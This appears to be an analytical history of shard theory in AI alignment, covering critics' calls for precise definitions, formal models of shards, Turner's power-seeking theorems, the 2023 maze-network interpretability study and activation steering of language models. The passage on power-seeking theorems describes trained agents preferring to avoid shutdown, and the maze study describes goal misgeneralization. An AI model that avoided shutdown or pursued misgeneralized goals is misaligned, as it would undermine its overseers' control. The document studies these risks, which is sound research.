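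Of the six explanations, Turner clearly endorses tiredness with the debate. His comments also fit the idea that the theory gave its believers nothing distinctive to do. He kept believing it, but thought more theory was worth little and turned to experiments whose methods anyone could use. He admits the theory was imprecise but treats this as a flaw in the writing. His remark about the pace of AI partly supports the explanation that the field moved to language models, though he still thought shards were a productive way to think about those models. He doesn't mention a change of job, and his post at Google DeepMind began in November 2023, eleven months after he switched to experiments. Nor does he mention a turn towards arguing for optimism about AI, which would have meant more of the arguing he was trying to get away from.

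## Attempts to make the theory precise

Turner blamed the theory's imprecision on how he had explained it, but several of its most careful readers suspected early on that nobody, including the founders, had settled what a shard was. In 2022, Jacy Reese Anthis divided the program into four parts in *Unpacking shard theory as hunch, question, theory, and insight*, and Turner replied in the comments that the theory could not yet make precise predictions. He instead predicted informally that an agent trained on mazes whose exit is always somewhere in the right half would probably acquire a separate tendency to go right, and would not simply search for the exit in every situation.

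### The missing definitions

*Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, which Lawrence Chan posted in December 2022, gives the most thorough list of gaps in the theory. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. The theory's founders said that shards bid for plans, but they had not specified what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works or how the bids combine into an action. Chan also didn't know how he would recognise a shard in a neural network or in himself. He asked for a formalism, even a toy one, to help people discuss the theory and make progress on it.

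In the comments, Chan explained why a loose definition was not enough. An agent's behaviour can almost always be divided into fragments that apply in different situations, even if the agent is a perfect utility maximiser. Shard theory's distinctive claim is that the fragments steer the agent towards different things, such as juice or sweets. Testing that claim requires saying where one fragment ends and the next begins.

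Chan praised the founders' ambition and expected good work from them, and Nate Soares of MIRI offered him a $3,000 prize for the summary.

A month later, Leon Lang reached a similar result by a different method in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. He identified ten main claims, six of which could be stated without mentioning shards. He tentatively accepted the definition of a shard but was undecided on all three claims that built on it. His difficulty with the definition came from credit assignment. Lang took shards to be sets of computations that were useful for steering towards reward in the past. But if an agent does something useless just before it does something that earns a reward, training may strengthen both actions. The useless habit is then part of the agent but not part of any shard, and the word "shard" labels some of the agent's computations without predicting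 anything about them. "Definitions do not constitute theorems," he wrote. Dropping "useful" from the definition would not help much, since a shard would then be more or less anything that training had strengthened.

Charlie Steiner was more concerned with the choices that a developer would have to make. The plan for aligning an AI by means of shards goes roughly like this. The developer gives the system a model of the world, trains it by RL on a chosen series of situations until it has shards for good things, and relies on those shards to protect themselves once the system can reflect on its own values. In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), Steiner argued that nobody knew how to choose the settings for these steps:

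- If the training situations are too simple, the agent learns rules that never refer to people.
- If they are too hard, it learns the wrong lessons. Steiner compared this to teaching someone chess by making them play the program Stockfish over and over, with a reward for each captured piece. They would learn to trade pieces and still lose.
- If the agent begins to protect its values too early, it locks in crude ones. If it begins too late, it has already started to exploit flaws in the reward.

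Turner replied that he had raised most of these open questions himself. He also thought value formation might be robust enough for the plan to work under almost any settings, even if nobody could know it yet. Steiner asked how anybody would find out, and added that a process is only ever robust to some range of choices, and people without a good theory are likely to make some choices outside that range. Steiner's argument seems stronger, at least for anyone who has to decide whether to train such a system. There was already some evidence that small details can matter. Chan pointed to tiny networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) by representing numbers as waves. The frequencies they learned varied with the random starting point, even though every network trained on the same data.

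Soares criticised Turner's most concrete proposal, a training schedule intended to produce an AI that cares about diamonds. He expected that rewards strong enough to make the system intelligent would also give it goals to do with understanding the world or saving memory. He also expected the interest in diamonds to break up into interests in glittering things or being near diamonds. His third objection, the most relevant to the missing definitions, was that when an agent with conflicting values reflects on them, the outcome depends on how it resolves the conflicts. For example, most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby, and the strength of each feeling doesn't determine which. Turner agreed that the process looked sensitive in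 some ways. He thought diamond values would probably survive, since an agent that has them can see that losing them would lead to fewer diamonds, but he wanted more serious work on the question, such as "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

Ngo objected that shard theory doesn't explain how rational agents emerge from shards. The theory's founders had written that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is one. Ngo wanted an account of the whole range from simple heuristics to agents, in which low-level pieces combine into higher-level ones that pursue goals more consistently. Another commenter observed that the theory began with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ended with shards that negotiate like rational agents, and asked how one became the other. People had already expected advanced AI to start as a bag of heuristics and end as something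 like a rational agent, and shard theory left the same transition unexplained for the shards within an agent.

Turner sketched how the gap might close. Suppose an agent has a dog shard and a diamond shard, and the dog shard makes it daydream about dogs when it should be working. The agent ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have, so both shards would gain from a procedure that avoids the waste. Turner thought that, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves, many agents made of shards would come to resemble maximisers of a utility function that the shards had approved. The commenter who had raised the question asked what would happen if the shards approved a bad function by mistake, or one that suited the AI but not people. The sketch gives a reason for agents to change in this direction, but answering these questions would require a rule for how much influence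 each shard keeps along the way.

### Attempts at a formal account

Garrett Baker tried to supply numbers in October 2022, in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*. He imagined an agent with one shard that wants doughnuts and another that wants to be thin, and gave each a number of bids to spend in each context:

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
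| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

If there are doughnuts both in the room and next door, the bids could add up, which gives 15 against 2, or multiply, which gives 50 against 1. If a shard's influence is its share of all the bids, the doughnut shard has 88 per cent with addition and 98 per cent with multiplication. Baker didn't know which rule was right, or how much a second doughnut in the same room should count. He proposed finding out by training agents in a simple grid of rooms, with rewards chosen to produce both shards. For example, eating a doughnut might earn 1 point immediately and lose 10 several steps later.

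When a commenter asked what shard theory predicts about real agents, Baker gave the example of an agent looking for cheese in a maze, which might have a cheese shard and a corner shard. The shard explanation would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the function that did was no shorter than a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. This is a good test because it counts against inventing a new shard for each surprise. But when the commenter asked what stops people from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard bid for it, Baker agreed that shards were supposed to be fairly far-sighted maximisers of expected utility. That makes the theory easier to test but removes one of its distinctive features. According to Chan, shard theory differs from older models of the mind as a set of subagents because shards need not be rational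 and by default do no planning of their own.

Baker hoped the next step would be to locate shards inside trained networks, but there is little sign that anyone took up his framework. The post has 11 karma on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* tag page, far below that year's median.

Chan put a smaller model in a footnote. Each shard has a single logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into the probability that the agent follows each shard's advice. If two shards both have logits of 0, the agent follows each one half the time. If one of them is good at steering the agent into situations that reinforce it, its logit might rise to 3 while the other stays at 0, and the other shard's probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^3), or about 5 per cent. The model shows how strategic shards could displace reflexes, but it assumes that the strategic shard's logit keeps rising and does not explain which shards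 become strategic or how context affects them.

In January 2023, Beren Millidge restated shard theory in machine learning terms. He distinguished direct optimisation, in which a system searches afresh for the best action each time, from amortised optimisation, in which it learns a mapping from situations to actions and reuses it. Policy-gradient training is amortised, so it produces cached behaviours. On his reading, a shard is a subnetwork that produces one such behaviour and is only loosely connected to the others. Shards compete because the network converts all their outputs into probabilities that must add up to 1. His best guess about coalitions was that two subnetworks might excite each other and so become active together.

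This version makes two claims that could turn out false. The first is that the network handles several candidate actions in parallel, rather than identifying its situation and then producing a single action. The second is that the network's parts are fairly separate. Millidge thought the evidence on separateness was mixed. Studies of image-recognition networks had found features that depended on large numbers of other features, which suggests one big circuit, but researchers had isolated some fairly independent circuits in language models. He knew of almost no such studies of large networks trained by policy gradients. He also didn't specify how loosely connected two subnetworks must be to count as separate shards, so a critic could dispute the result of any such study.

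Lang used Millidge's account to describe bidding. In his description, the network adds together the shards' contributions to each action, then turns the totals into probabilities. He declined to guess whether real networks work this way and recommended looking inside them.

Turner's own attempts were brief. In the most quantitative, a comment he wrote in a few minutes, he argued that an AI would very probably be safe if three assumptions held. The first is that the system has no dangerous goals before RL begins. The second is that developers can choose training situations and rewards so that "bad" circuits explain only a small percentage of the variance in the network's logits. The third is that below some percentage, such circuits almost never cause a catastrophe.

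The argument does not require anyone to grade every action the AI takes, but the second assumption contains most of Steiner's free parameters. Variance is also a poor measure of a shard's influence, because shards are supposed to be inactive most of the time. Suppose a bad circuit adds 10 to the logit of a harmful action in one situation out of 10,000 and does nothing otherwise. Its variance is about 0.01, which is about 1 per cent of the total if the only other circuit has a variance of 1. Yet in that one situation it multiplies the odds of the harmful action by about 22,000. Turner did not think variance was an especially good measure and offered it only to indicate a promising direction.

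In autumn 2024, Turner advertised through MATS for new members of Team Shard and listed formalising shard theory as one of two research areas. He wrote that the theory had helped to produce steering vectors and other empirical results, and that it seemed time for "firmer mathematical footing". The team's known results are in the other area, discovering new techniques. By March 2026, the tag page listed no formal account of shards from anyone who had answered the advertisement.

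Jacob Drori made the most exact proposal in 2025, in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. He took Pope and Turner's definition, which traces each shard to a group of similar reinforcement events, and replaced each vague part with something measurable. A computation becomes a direction in the space of the network's parameters. A reinforcement event becomes one RL update, meaning the list of changes that a training step makes to the parameters. To decide which updates are similar, he suggested a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each input as a sum of only a few of them:

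update ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the a's equal to 0

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is how much of that direction a particular update contains. A shard is one of the d's. Two updates are similar if they both contain the same direction, and one update can contribute to several shards.

The obvious obstacle is size. In a model with a billion parameters, each update is a list of a billion numbers, so a dictionary of 10,000 directions would contain ten trillion. Drori suggested studying a small part of the model, training the autoencoder alongside the model so that only recent updates need to be stored, and compressing the dictionary. It might also be impossible to rebuild updates from only a few directions, but Drori was encouraged by Mukherjee and colleagues' (2025) finding that RL changes a language model's parameters very sparsely. He concluded that maybe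 someone should try it, and there is no sign that anyone has.

Drori's definition covers only how a shard originates. An autoencoder can find some dictionary for almost any data, so finding one would not confirm the theory. Someone would still have to remove a direction from the trained model and check whether the model's behaviour changed only in the situations where training had reinforced that direction. The definition also leaves out bidding, which Baker and Chan had tried to describe. But it is the first of these definitions that a programmer could apply to a real model without deciding beforehand what its shards are.

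### Two shards or one utility function?

A simple example shows the problem with an undefined term. Suppose an agent goes to the cheese when it is within three steps of it, and to the top-right corner otherwise. In shard terms, a corner shard always adds 2 to the logit for going to the corner, and a cheese shard adds 4 to the logit for going to the cheese, but only within three steps. Near the cheese, the agent goes to the cheese with probability e^4 / (e^4 + e^2), about 0.88. Further away, the cheese shard is inactive and the probability drops to e^0 / (e^0 + e^2), about 0.12.

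A single utility function can describe the same behaviour. It assigns the corner a value of 2, and the cheese a value of 4 if it is within three steps and 0 if it isn't. If the agent picks between the corner and the cheese by the same exponential rule, the two descriptions are the same formula and give the same probabilities, so no record of its moves could be evidence for one over the other.

The descriptions come apart only if the utility function has to rank outcomes in a way that doesn't change as the agent moves. Two mazes would test this:

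- In the first maze, the path splits at the start. The agent can walk 10 steps to the cheese or 20 steps to the corner.
- In the second, the agent walks 8 steps down a single corridor before the path splits. It then has 2 steps left to the cheese or 12 to the corner.

Because the total distances are the same in both mazes, an agent with one stable ranking, based on what it reaches and how far it walks, will choose the same way in both. This is true even if the ranking gives less weight to cheese that is further from the start. The agent with two shards will choose the cheese about 12 per cent of the time in the first maze and 88 per cent in the second, because the cheese shard is active when it chooses in the second.

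A utility function could still describe the agent if the value of the cheese depended on where the agent was standing when it chose. Turner had pointed out on AXRP in September 2021, before shard theory existed, that any agent trivially maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever actually happens and 0 to everything else. Behaviour can therefore refute a particular utility function written down in advance, but not the claim that the agent has some utility function. Shard explanations have the same problem, since a theorist can always add another shard. The fairest way to choose between the two descriptions is Baker's test of brevity, which favours the one that predicts moves in new mazes with fewer adjustable numbers.

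Turner's team faced this question with a real maze-solving network in 2023. They wrote down a candidate utility function for an agent that values being closer to the top-right corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game, and cares less about later rewards. Such an agent should be influenced by how many steps away the cheese is, and hardly at all by its straight-line distance through the walls. The team doubted that this kind of function would predict the network well but thought it deserved a fair test. Two simple shards wouldn't have been enough either, as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) warned that the agent's goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the corner.

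### The power-seeking theorems

Turner's earlier work on power-seeking had the exact definitions and theorems that critics found missing from shard theory. A later extension shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on, and by carrying on it can reach any of n states that it can then revisit indefinitely. It receives the reward for shutting down only once. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is its best choice only when the reward for it is higher than the reward for each of the n other states. If the n + 1 rewards are shuffled at random among the states, shutdown receives the highest one with probability 1/(n + 1). With nine states to revisit, carrying on is therefore the best choice in at least 90 per cent of the shuffles.

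In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar applied this argument to trained agents. They considered only goals consistent with training, meaning goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. If the choice about shutdown arises in states that never occurred in training, shuffling the rewards of those states leaves the goals consistent with training, so the theorem still holds. They also assumed that training picks one of the consistent goals at random.

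Turner objected strongly in the comments on the forum version. In the maze experiments, training had always put the cheese somewhere in the top-right 25 squares. The goals consistent with that training include reaching the bottom-left square of any new maze, and countless others just as odd. Very few of them would send the agent to the top-right corner or the cheese, so the assumption gave almost no probability to what the network did. Turner had predicted roughly the right behaviour in advance by asking which tendencies past rewards would have strengthened. He thought being right mattered more than being formal.

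Victoria Krakovna replied that it is hard to tell whether an informal claim is right. She knew what kind of object a utility function was, but a shard could be a policy, a utility function restricted to one context, or something else. Turner spoke of an agent's "motivations" without defining them, and nothing she had read ruled out treating shards as subagents, each with a utility function. She thought it was a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory, Chan's, came from outside the team, and she urged Turner to write a definitive paper.

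Krakovna also said that her theorem was meant to predict only whether agents would seek power, not where they would go in a maze. Turner accepted this and admitted that he had confused two terms in her title, though he still thought her assumptions about training were unrealistic. He defended shard theory by arguing that people can grade a prediction even when the intuitions behind it are vague. That is true, but a successful prediction supports a theory only if the theory implies it, and nobody could check whether the maze prediction followed from shard theory or from Turner's good judgement about networks.

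He did agree that the theory needed more precision. He told Krakovna that he had started the maze project for this reason, and that the project had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards. More than a year later, Alejandro Aristizabal's *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) used the same network and still described its aim as progress towards such a definition.

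The theorems had not settled the argument about power-seeking either. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenged the claim they were meant to support, that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Turner told Krakovna that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the subject. He had moved to shard theory, even though it had no proofs, because he thought it was closer to how real systems learn. If he had come to think that experiments mattered more, more mathematics would probably not have kept him working on it.

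### Does imprecision explain the decline?

The lack of precise definitions can't by itself explain why shard theory grew in one half-year and stopped growing in the next, because the theory had always lacked them. Baker complained in October 2022 that nobody could attach numbers to the theory's concepts, and Turner conceded the lack of precise predictions to Anthis before the year ended. Posting was at its height at the time. The problem led to more work for a while, since several of the posts of January 2023 were attempts to solve it. None of the critics mentioned here gave the lack of definitions as a reason for losing interest.

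The theory's imprecision may have affected Turner's decision indirectly. If he remembered his motives correctly when he wrote to Krakovna, he began the maze experiments partly to find out what shards were. But the experiments led to steering vectors, which work without a definition of a shard, and finishing the definition became less urgent.

The effect on other people was probably larger. Krakovna and Kramar published their extension of the power-seeking theorems about ten months after Turner had abandoned the subject. They could do this without his help and despite his objections because his papers contained definitions they could build on. Infra-Bayesianism likewise had enough settled mathematics for Brittany Gelb to write a series of posts on it in 2025. People who wanted to continue shard theory mostly first had to decide what a shard was, and Baker, Millidge and Drori gave three different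 answers. A theory can keep attracting posts without formal definitions, as simulator theory did, but their absence made shard theory unusually dependent on two people.

The uncertainty about what the theory claims has lasted. In March 2026, a LessWrong user proposed in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* to re-evaluate the theory now that researchers can read some of a model's reasoning. The user took the theory's claims from Chan's 2022 summary, including the claim that shards which plan strategically will eventually take control of the agent. The user had always thought of this as an objection to shard theory, but was no longer sure whether it was instead part of the theory.

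## The maze experiments of 2023 and the move to steering

Only one group ran a sustained experimental test of shard theory under that name. In early 2023 Turner and his MATS team studied a maze-solving network, looking for separate goals that became active in different situations. They published the study twice under the title *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, first as a LessWrong post in March and then as a paper in October. By then, a technique from the project had already drawn more attention than the team's original question.

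### The network

The team studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained for earlier research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once it leaves its training environment. The network controls a simulated mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the game. In training the cheese was always somewhere in the 25 squares at the top right, but in the test mazes it could be anywhere.

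The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. In the test mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner instead. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and the researchers could identify the "decision square" where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner.

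The behaviour fits Turner's 2022 prediction to Anthis about mazes with the exit always on the right. But Langosco's group had already shown that agents like this one sometimes head for the corner, so it was not a new finding. Researchers still didn't know how the mouse "chose", or what the choice looked like inside the network.

### The forecasts

On 1 March 2023 Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to write down forecasts before he released any findings. His team had finished the first phase of its experiments and had recorded its own predictions along the way. He promised to publish the results however they came out.

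One question offered three descriptions of the network's goals. Four readers put numbers on at least part of it:

| Reader | One objective that it plans towards | Several goals, active in different contexts | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The team concluded that the network had several contextual goals. One way to grade the readers' forecasts against that conclusion is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, where lower is better. B scores 0.26, C 1.14 and D 1.37, while giving each answer a probability of one third would score 0.67. But the team also warned that the mouse had goals beyond the cheese and the corner, which partly supports the answer "weirder". If that had been the right answer, C would have scored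 0.14 and B 0.86. D comes last either way, so the forecasts give a clear result only on the single planned objective.

Readers also estimated how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Most gave between 60 and 85 per cent. Reader A wrote "conclude what you want%", a fair complaint, since the question was about the researchers' verdict rather than anything they would measure.

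The forecasts of behaviour are more useful because readers gave reasons. One expected the mouse to head for the top right but turn towards the cheese when it was near, with nearness depending on straight-line distance rather than walking distance. This reader thought a convolutional network could easily learn "go to nearby cheese" in the same form for every part of the picture, but had also discussed the results with the team and tried to discount what they had said. Another expected several algorithms at once, so that the mouse would go to the cheese within some distance and to the corner otherwise. Neither explanation used the idea of a shard, and people could come close to the right answer from general knowledge of how such networks learn.

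Turner promised to review the predictions in both posts, but LessWrong's *Shard Theory* tag page lists no such review, and no official scores exist. One reader had predicted with 75 per cent confidence that the team would fail to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. When the reader later asked for the figures, Turner guessed that redirection worked about 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right. He added that the team did not have answers to all of its own questions.

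### What predicted the mouse's choice

For the October paper the team ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, did better with only three features:

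- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

With these three features it predicted 82.4 per cent of outcomes correctly, which removes nearly two-fifths of the errors. In all three cases, greater distance made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The first feature mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it, but only to 81.9 per cent without the second and 81.7 per cent without the third. In one maze the mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese that was further from the corner.

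Shard theory can easily explain this. Reward had strengthened cheese-seeking only when the cheese was near the top right, so the cheese shard should be more active in similar situations. But the team's rival utility function also makes cheese near the corner more attractive, because it assigns value to being near the corner. The strongest effect therefore doesn't distinguish the two accounts very well.

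The third feature, straight-line distance from the decision square, should hardly matter to an agent with that utility function. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether it matters after accounting for walking distance, and the team predicted from shard theory that it would. This was their most distinctive prediction about behaviour, but it has the weakest support. Dropping the feature lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy at all. The team also looked briefly at 13 networks, including the main one, trained with cheese regions of different sizes. Greater distance on the other two measures made cheese-seeking less likely in all 13. Greater straight-line distance made it less likely in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

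The team could reply that dropping the number of steps as a predictor reduces accuracy even less, and that they were sure steps mattered because they had edited mazes by hand and seen the mouse's choice change. That is reasonable, but they had no comparable check for straight-line distance. By April 2023 Turner regretted making the straight-line distance effect a headline result. The main text of the October paper still described the mouse's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, while its appendix was more cautious.

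The regression also used only one choice per maze, so it can't show whether the mouse's priorities shift as it walks. Such a shift would distinguish two shards from a single stable ranking of outcomes. The team noted this limit and suspected the priorities did shift, but put off a rigorous test until they understood the network better.

### Inside the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Peli Grietzer, a team member, noticed that channel 55 had positive activations wherever the cheese was. The team then inspected the rest and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location.

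To check what these channels did, the researchers overwrote them with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the most likely move at the decision square 11 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere.

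The result looks weaker on a second measure, the average change in action probabilities over every square in 30 mazes. The swap changed them by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when its location was random. Swapping 11 other channels changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 per cent respectively. Turner had expected a clearer result if the hypothesis were true, though averaging over all squares can obscure a large change at the few that matter.

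In the most striking result, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best in the upper right. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct route to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. At 0.647 per move, the mouse has about a 1.3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move (0.647^10), although it can still turn back after making one. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

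They had found another method first, and it was even simpler. With the mouse on its starting square, they recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. In the March post's simplified example, with two activations instead of 32,768, the values are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations would be (5, 4), the network continues with (4, 3). On the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese, but on other squares it isn't guaranteed to have a sensible effect.

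In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square, whereas adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behavior incoherent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect, and the vector transferred to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. Grietzer suggested that the subtraction blinded the mouse to cheese in one place. That would explain the limited transfer, and also why adding the vector did nothing, since the mouse could already see the cheese. In some mazes the steered mouse behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, but in a few it didn't. The team also made a "top-right vector", which strengthened the pull of the corner when they added it but did not weaken the pull when they subtracted it.

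### Did the team find shards?

One commenter on the March post liked the work but could not see its connection to shard theory, other than "it being Team Shard". Turner answered that, under the theory, agents should have several contextual goals, past reinforcement should predict which goal is active, and each goal should consist of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. He wrote that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them.

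In a later comment, Turner called the study "strong mechanistic and behavioral evidence" for the theory. He pointed out that going to the top-right region does not maximise reward even in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese among 25 squares. Training had nevertheless produced a pull towards that region, which he took to refute very confident versions of the view that RL selects for reward-maximising goals. Another commenter doubted that anyone held a view that strong, since it would imply that networks always end up memorising their training data.

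The behaviour is evidence against the mouse having one fixed goal, whether reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. The evidence from inside the network is weaker than it first looks, because all 11 channels concern cheese, and a mouse that wanted only cheese would also need to represent where it was. The team claimed to have located circuits for only one of the network's goals. They did not isolate a corner shard or show how the two influences combine.

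A commenter asked why channel 55 was part of the mouse's motivation and not simply its belief about the cheese's location. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to mechanical parts that don't look like motivations. That may be true, but it is equally true of an agent with a single goal. Grietzer's answer was better. He said that different cheese channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not do. The team had some preliminary evidence of this but acknowledged that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of the channels.

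The behaviour may also have come simply from training that was too narrow. A commenter on the team's statistical follow-up in April predicted that small improvements, such as letting the cheese appear in two corners, would produce a mouse that nearly always found it. They also gave even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in test mazes. Turner replied that the existing network was already very good at its training task, and that even a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region sometimes went to the corner. He said he would be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90 per cent, but didn't think the answer would help or hurt shard theory much as an account of language models. There is no sign that anyone ran the experiment.

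A researcher who thought of networks as bundles of rules of thumb would also have expected roughly what the team saw, with one rule for moving up and right and another for moving toward nearby cheese. This is a concrete example of Ngo's complaint about the theory, and the public forecasts support it. The study also covered just one small network playing one game, with only a brief look at related networks.

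It is hard to say which result would have counted against the theory. A mouse that went to the cheese from any distance would have contradicted Turner's prediction to Anthis, but a defender could have said that the cheese shard had generalised widely. The prediction about straight-line distance was easier to test, and it arguably failed in the second batch of runs. The team became less confident in the effect but not, as far as anyone can tell, in the theory. The predictions form did not ask people to write down what they would expect if their assumptions were false. A reader of the predictions post had warned that this would make it easy to explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions one likes best.

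The maze study therefore mainly supports claims that shard theory shares with its rivals, as one would expect if the theory was too imprecise to test. The team did not see the project as a failure, however, and had little reason to.

### The missing follow-ups

Very few people tested the claim about situational goals again, and those who did mostly returned to the same network. In July 2023 a student on ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers, concluded that the mouse's errors might come from specific channels that did not work well in unfamiliar mazes, which sounds more like a fault than a second goal. In a September 2024 post that received no comments, Alejandro Aristizabal tested whether cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around it. He used empty mazes, cheese in chosen positions and probes of the network's layers.

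The tag page lists no results from the shutdown experiment that Leon Lang proposed in January 2023. Gradient routing, which Turner's mentees developed in 2024, doesn't test the theory either, because it imposes a separation inside the network and so can't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

Shard theory made a large claim about human values, and its one test was ambiguous, so it seemed to need more experiments, on larger agents and with other rewards. Turner's team had the tools and funding to run them, but instead worked on steering, building on the cheese vector.

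### From the cheese vector to GPT-2-XL

The March post already shows the team's interest moving toward steering. They asked "who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory" when one can try something interesting immediately. They proposed that researchers might change deep properties of a model by simple arithmetic on its activations. For example, one could run a language model on text that invites nice replies and on text that invites nasty ones, take the difference in activations, and add this "niceness vector" from then on. In January, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner had put a 60 per cent probability on the technique being able to change a language model's values quickly without retraining. He lowered this to 35 per cent on 4 March, after some other vectors had failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65 per cent five days later.

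In May the team reported that it worked on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The method takes two short prompts with opposite meanings, such as "Love" and "Hate":

steering vector = activations on "Love" − activations on "Hate"

steered activations = ordinary activations + coefficient × steering vector

The researcher picks one layer, computes the vector there, and adds it, multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength, while the model processes a new prompt. Suppose the chosen layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector (2, −1). If an angry prompt would normally produce (0, 4), a coefficient of 2 changes this to (4, 2). If later layers score affectionate words by taking the first number minus the second, the score rises from −4 to 2, and the model becomes much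 more likely to choose those words. In one of the team's examples, GPT-2-XL continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because" with an insult, but with a declaration of love when the vector was added.

The team wrote up the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The final version reports the best results at the time for making text less toxic and turning negative text positive, on models including LLaMA-3 and OPT, with little effect on unrelated tasks. The method needs one pair of prompts and no further training, so a researcher can try an idea within minutes.

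How much of this came from shard theory is debatable. Turner said that he would not have attempted the maze project or its interventions without the theory, but that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved. According to the March post, other researchers' work on a "truth vector" in language models immediately inspired the cheese vector. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had also extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022. Shard theory may well have led Turner to expect that simple edits could redirect a network, but others had arrived at similar edits without it.

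People could use steering without shard theory because the technique requires only that some directions in a network's activations correspond to properties of its output. The calculation is the same whether the network has one goal or many, and however reward formed them. For the same reason, a successful steering vector is only slight evidence for shard theory.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, made the method more reliable by averaging the difference over many pairs of examples of a behaviour, such as factual and invented answers. Its co-authors included Turner and Evan Hubinger, who had helped to develop the idea of deceptive alignment and was not a shard theorist. By autumn 2024 Turner was describing steering vectors as a small research subfield of their own. After Anthropic released a version of Claude in 2024 that it had steered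 to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner commented on the maze post that he had predicted the importance of such methods. He asked people to cite the maze and GPT-2 papers, which he thought they were neglecting, but did not ask them to cite shard theory.

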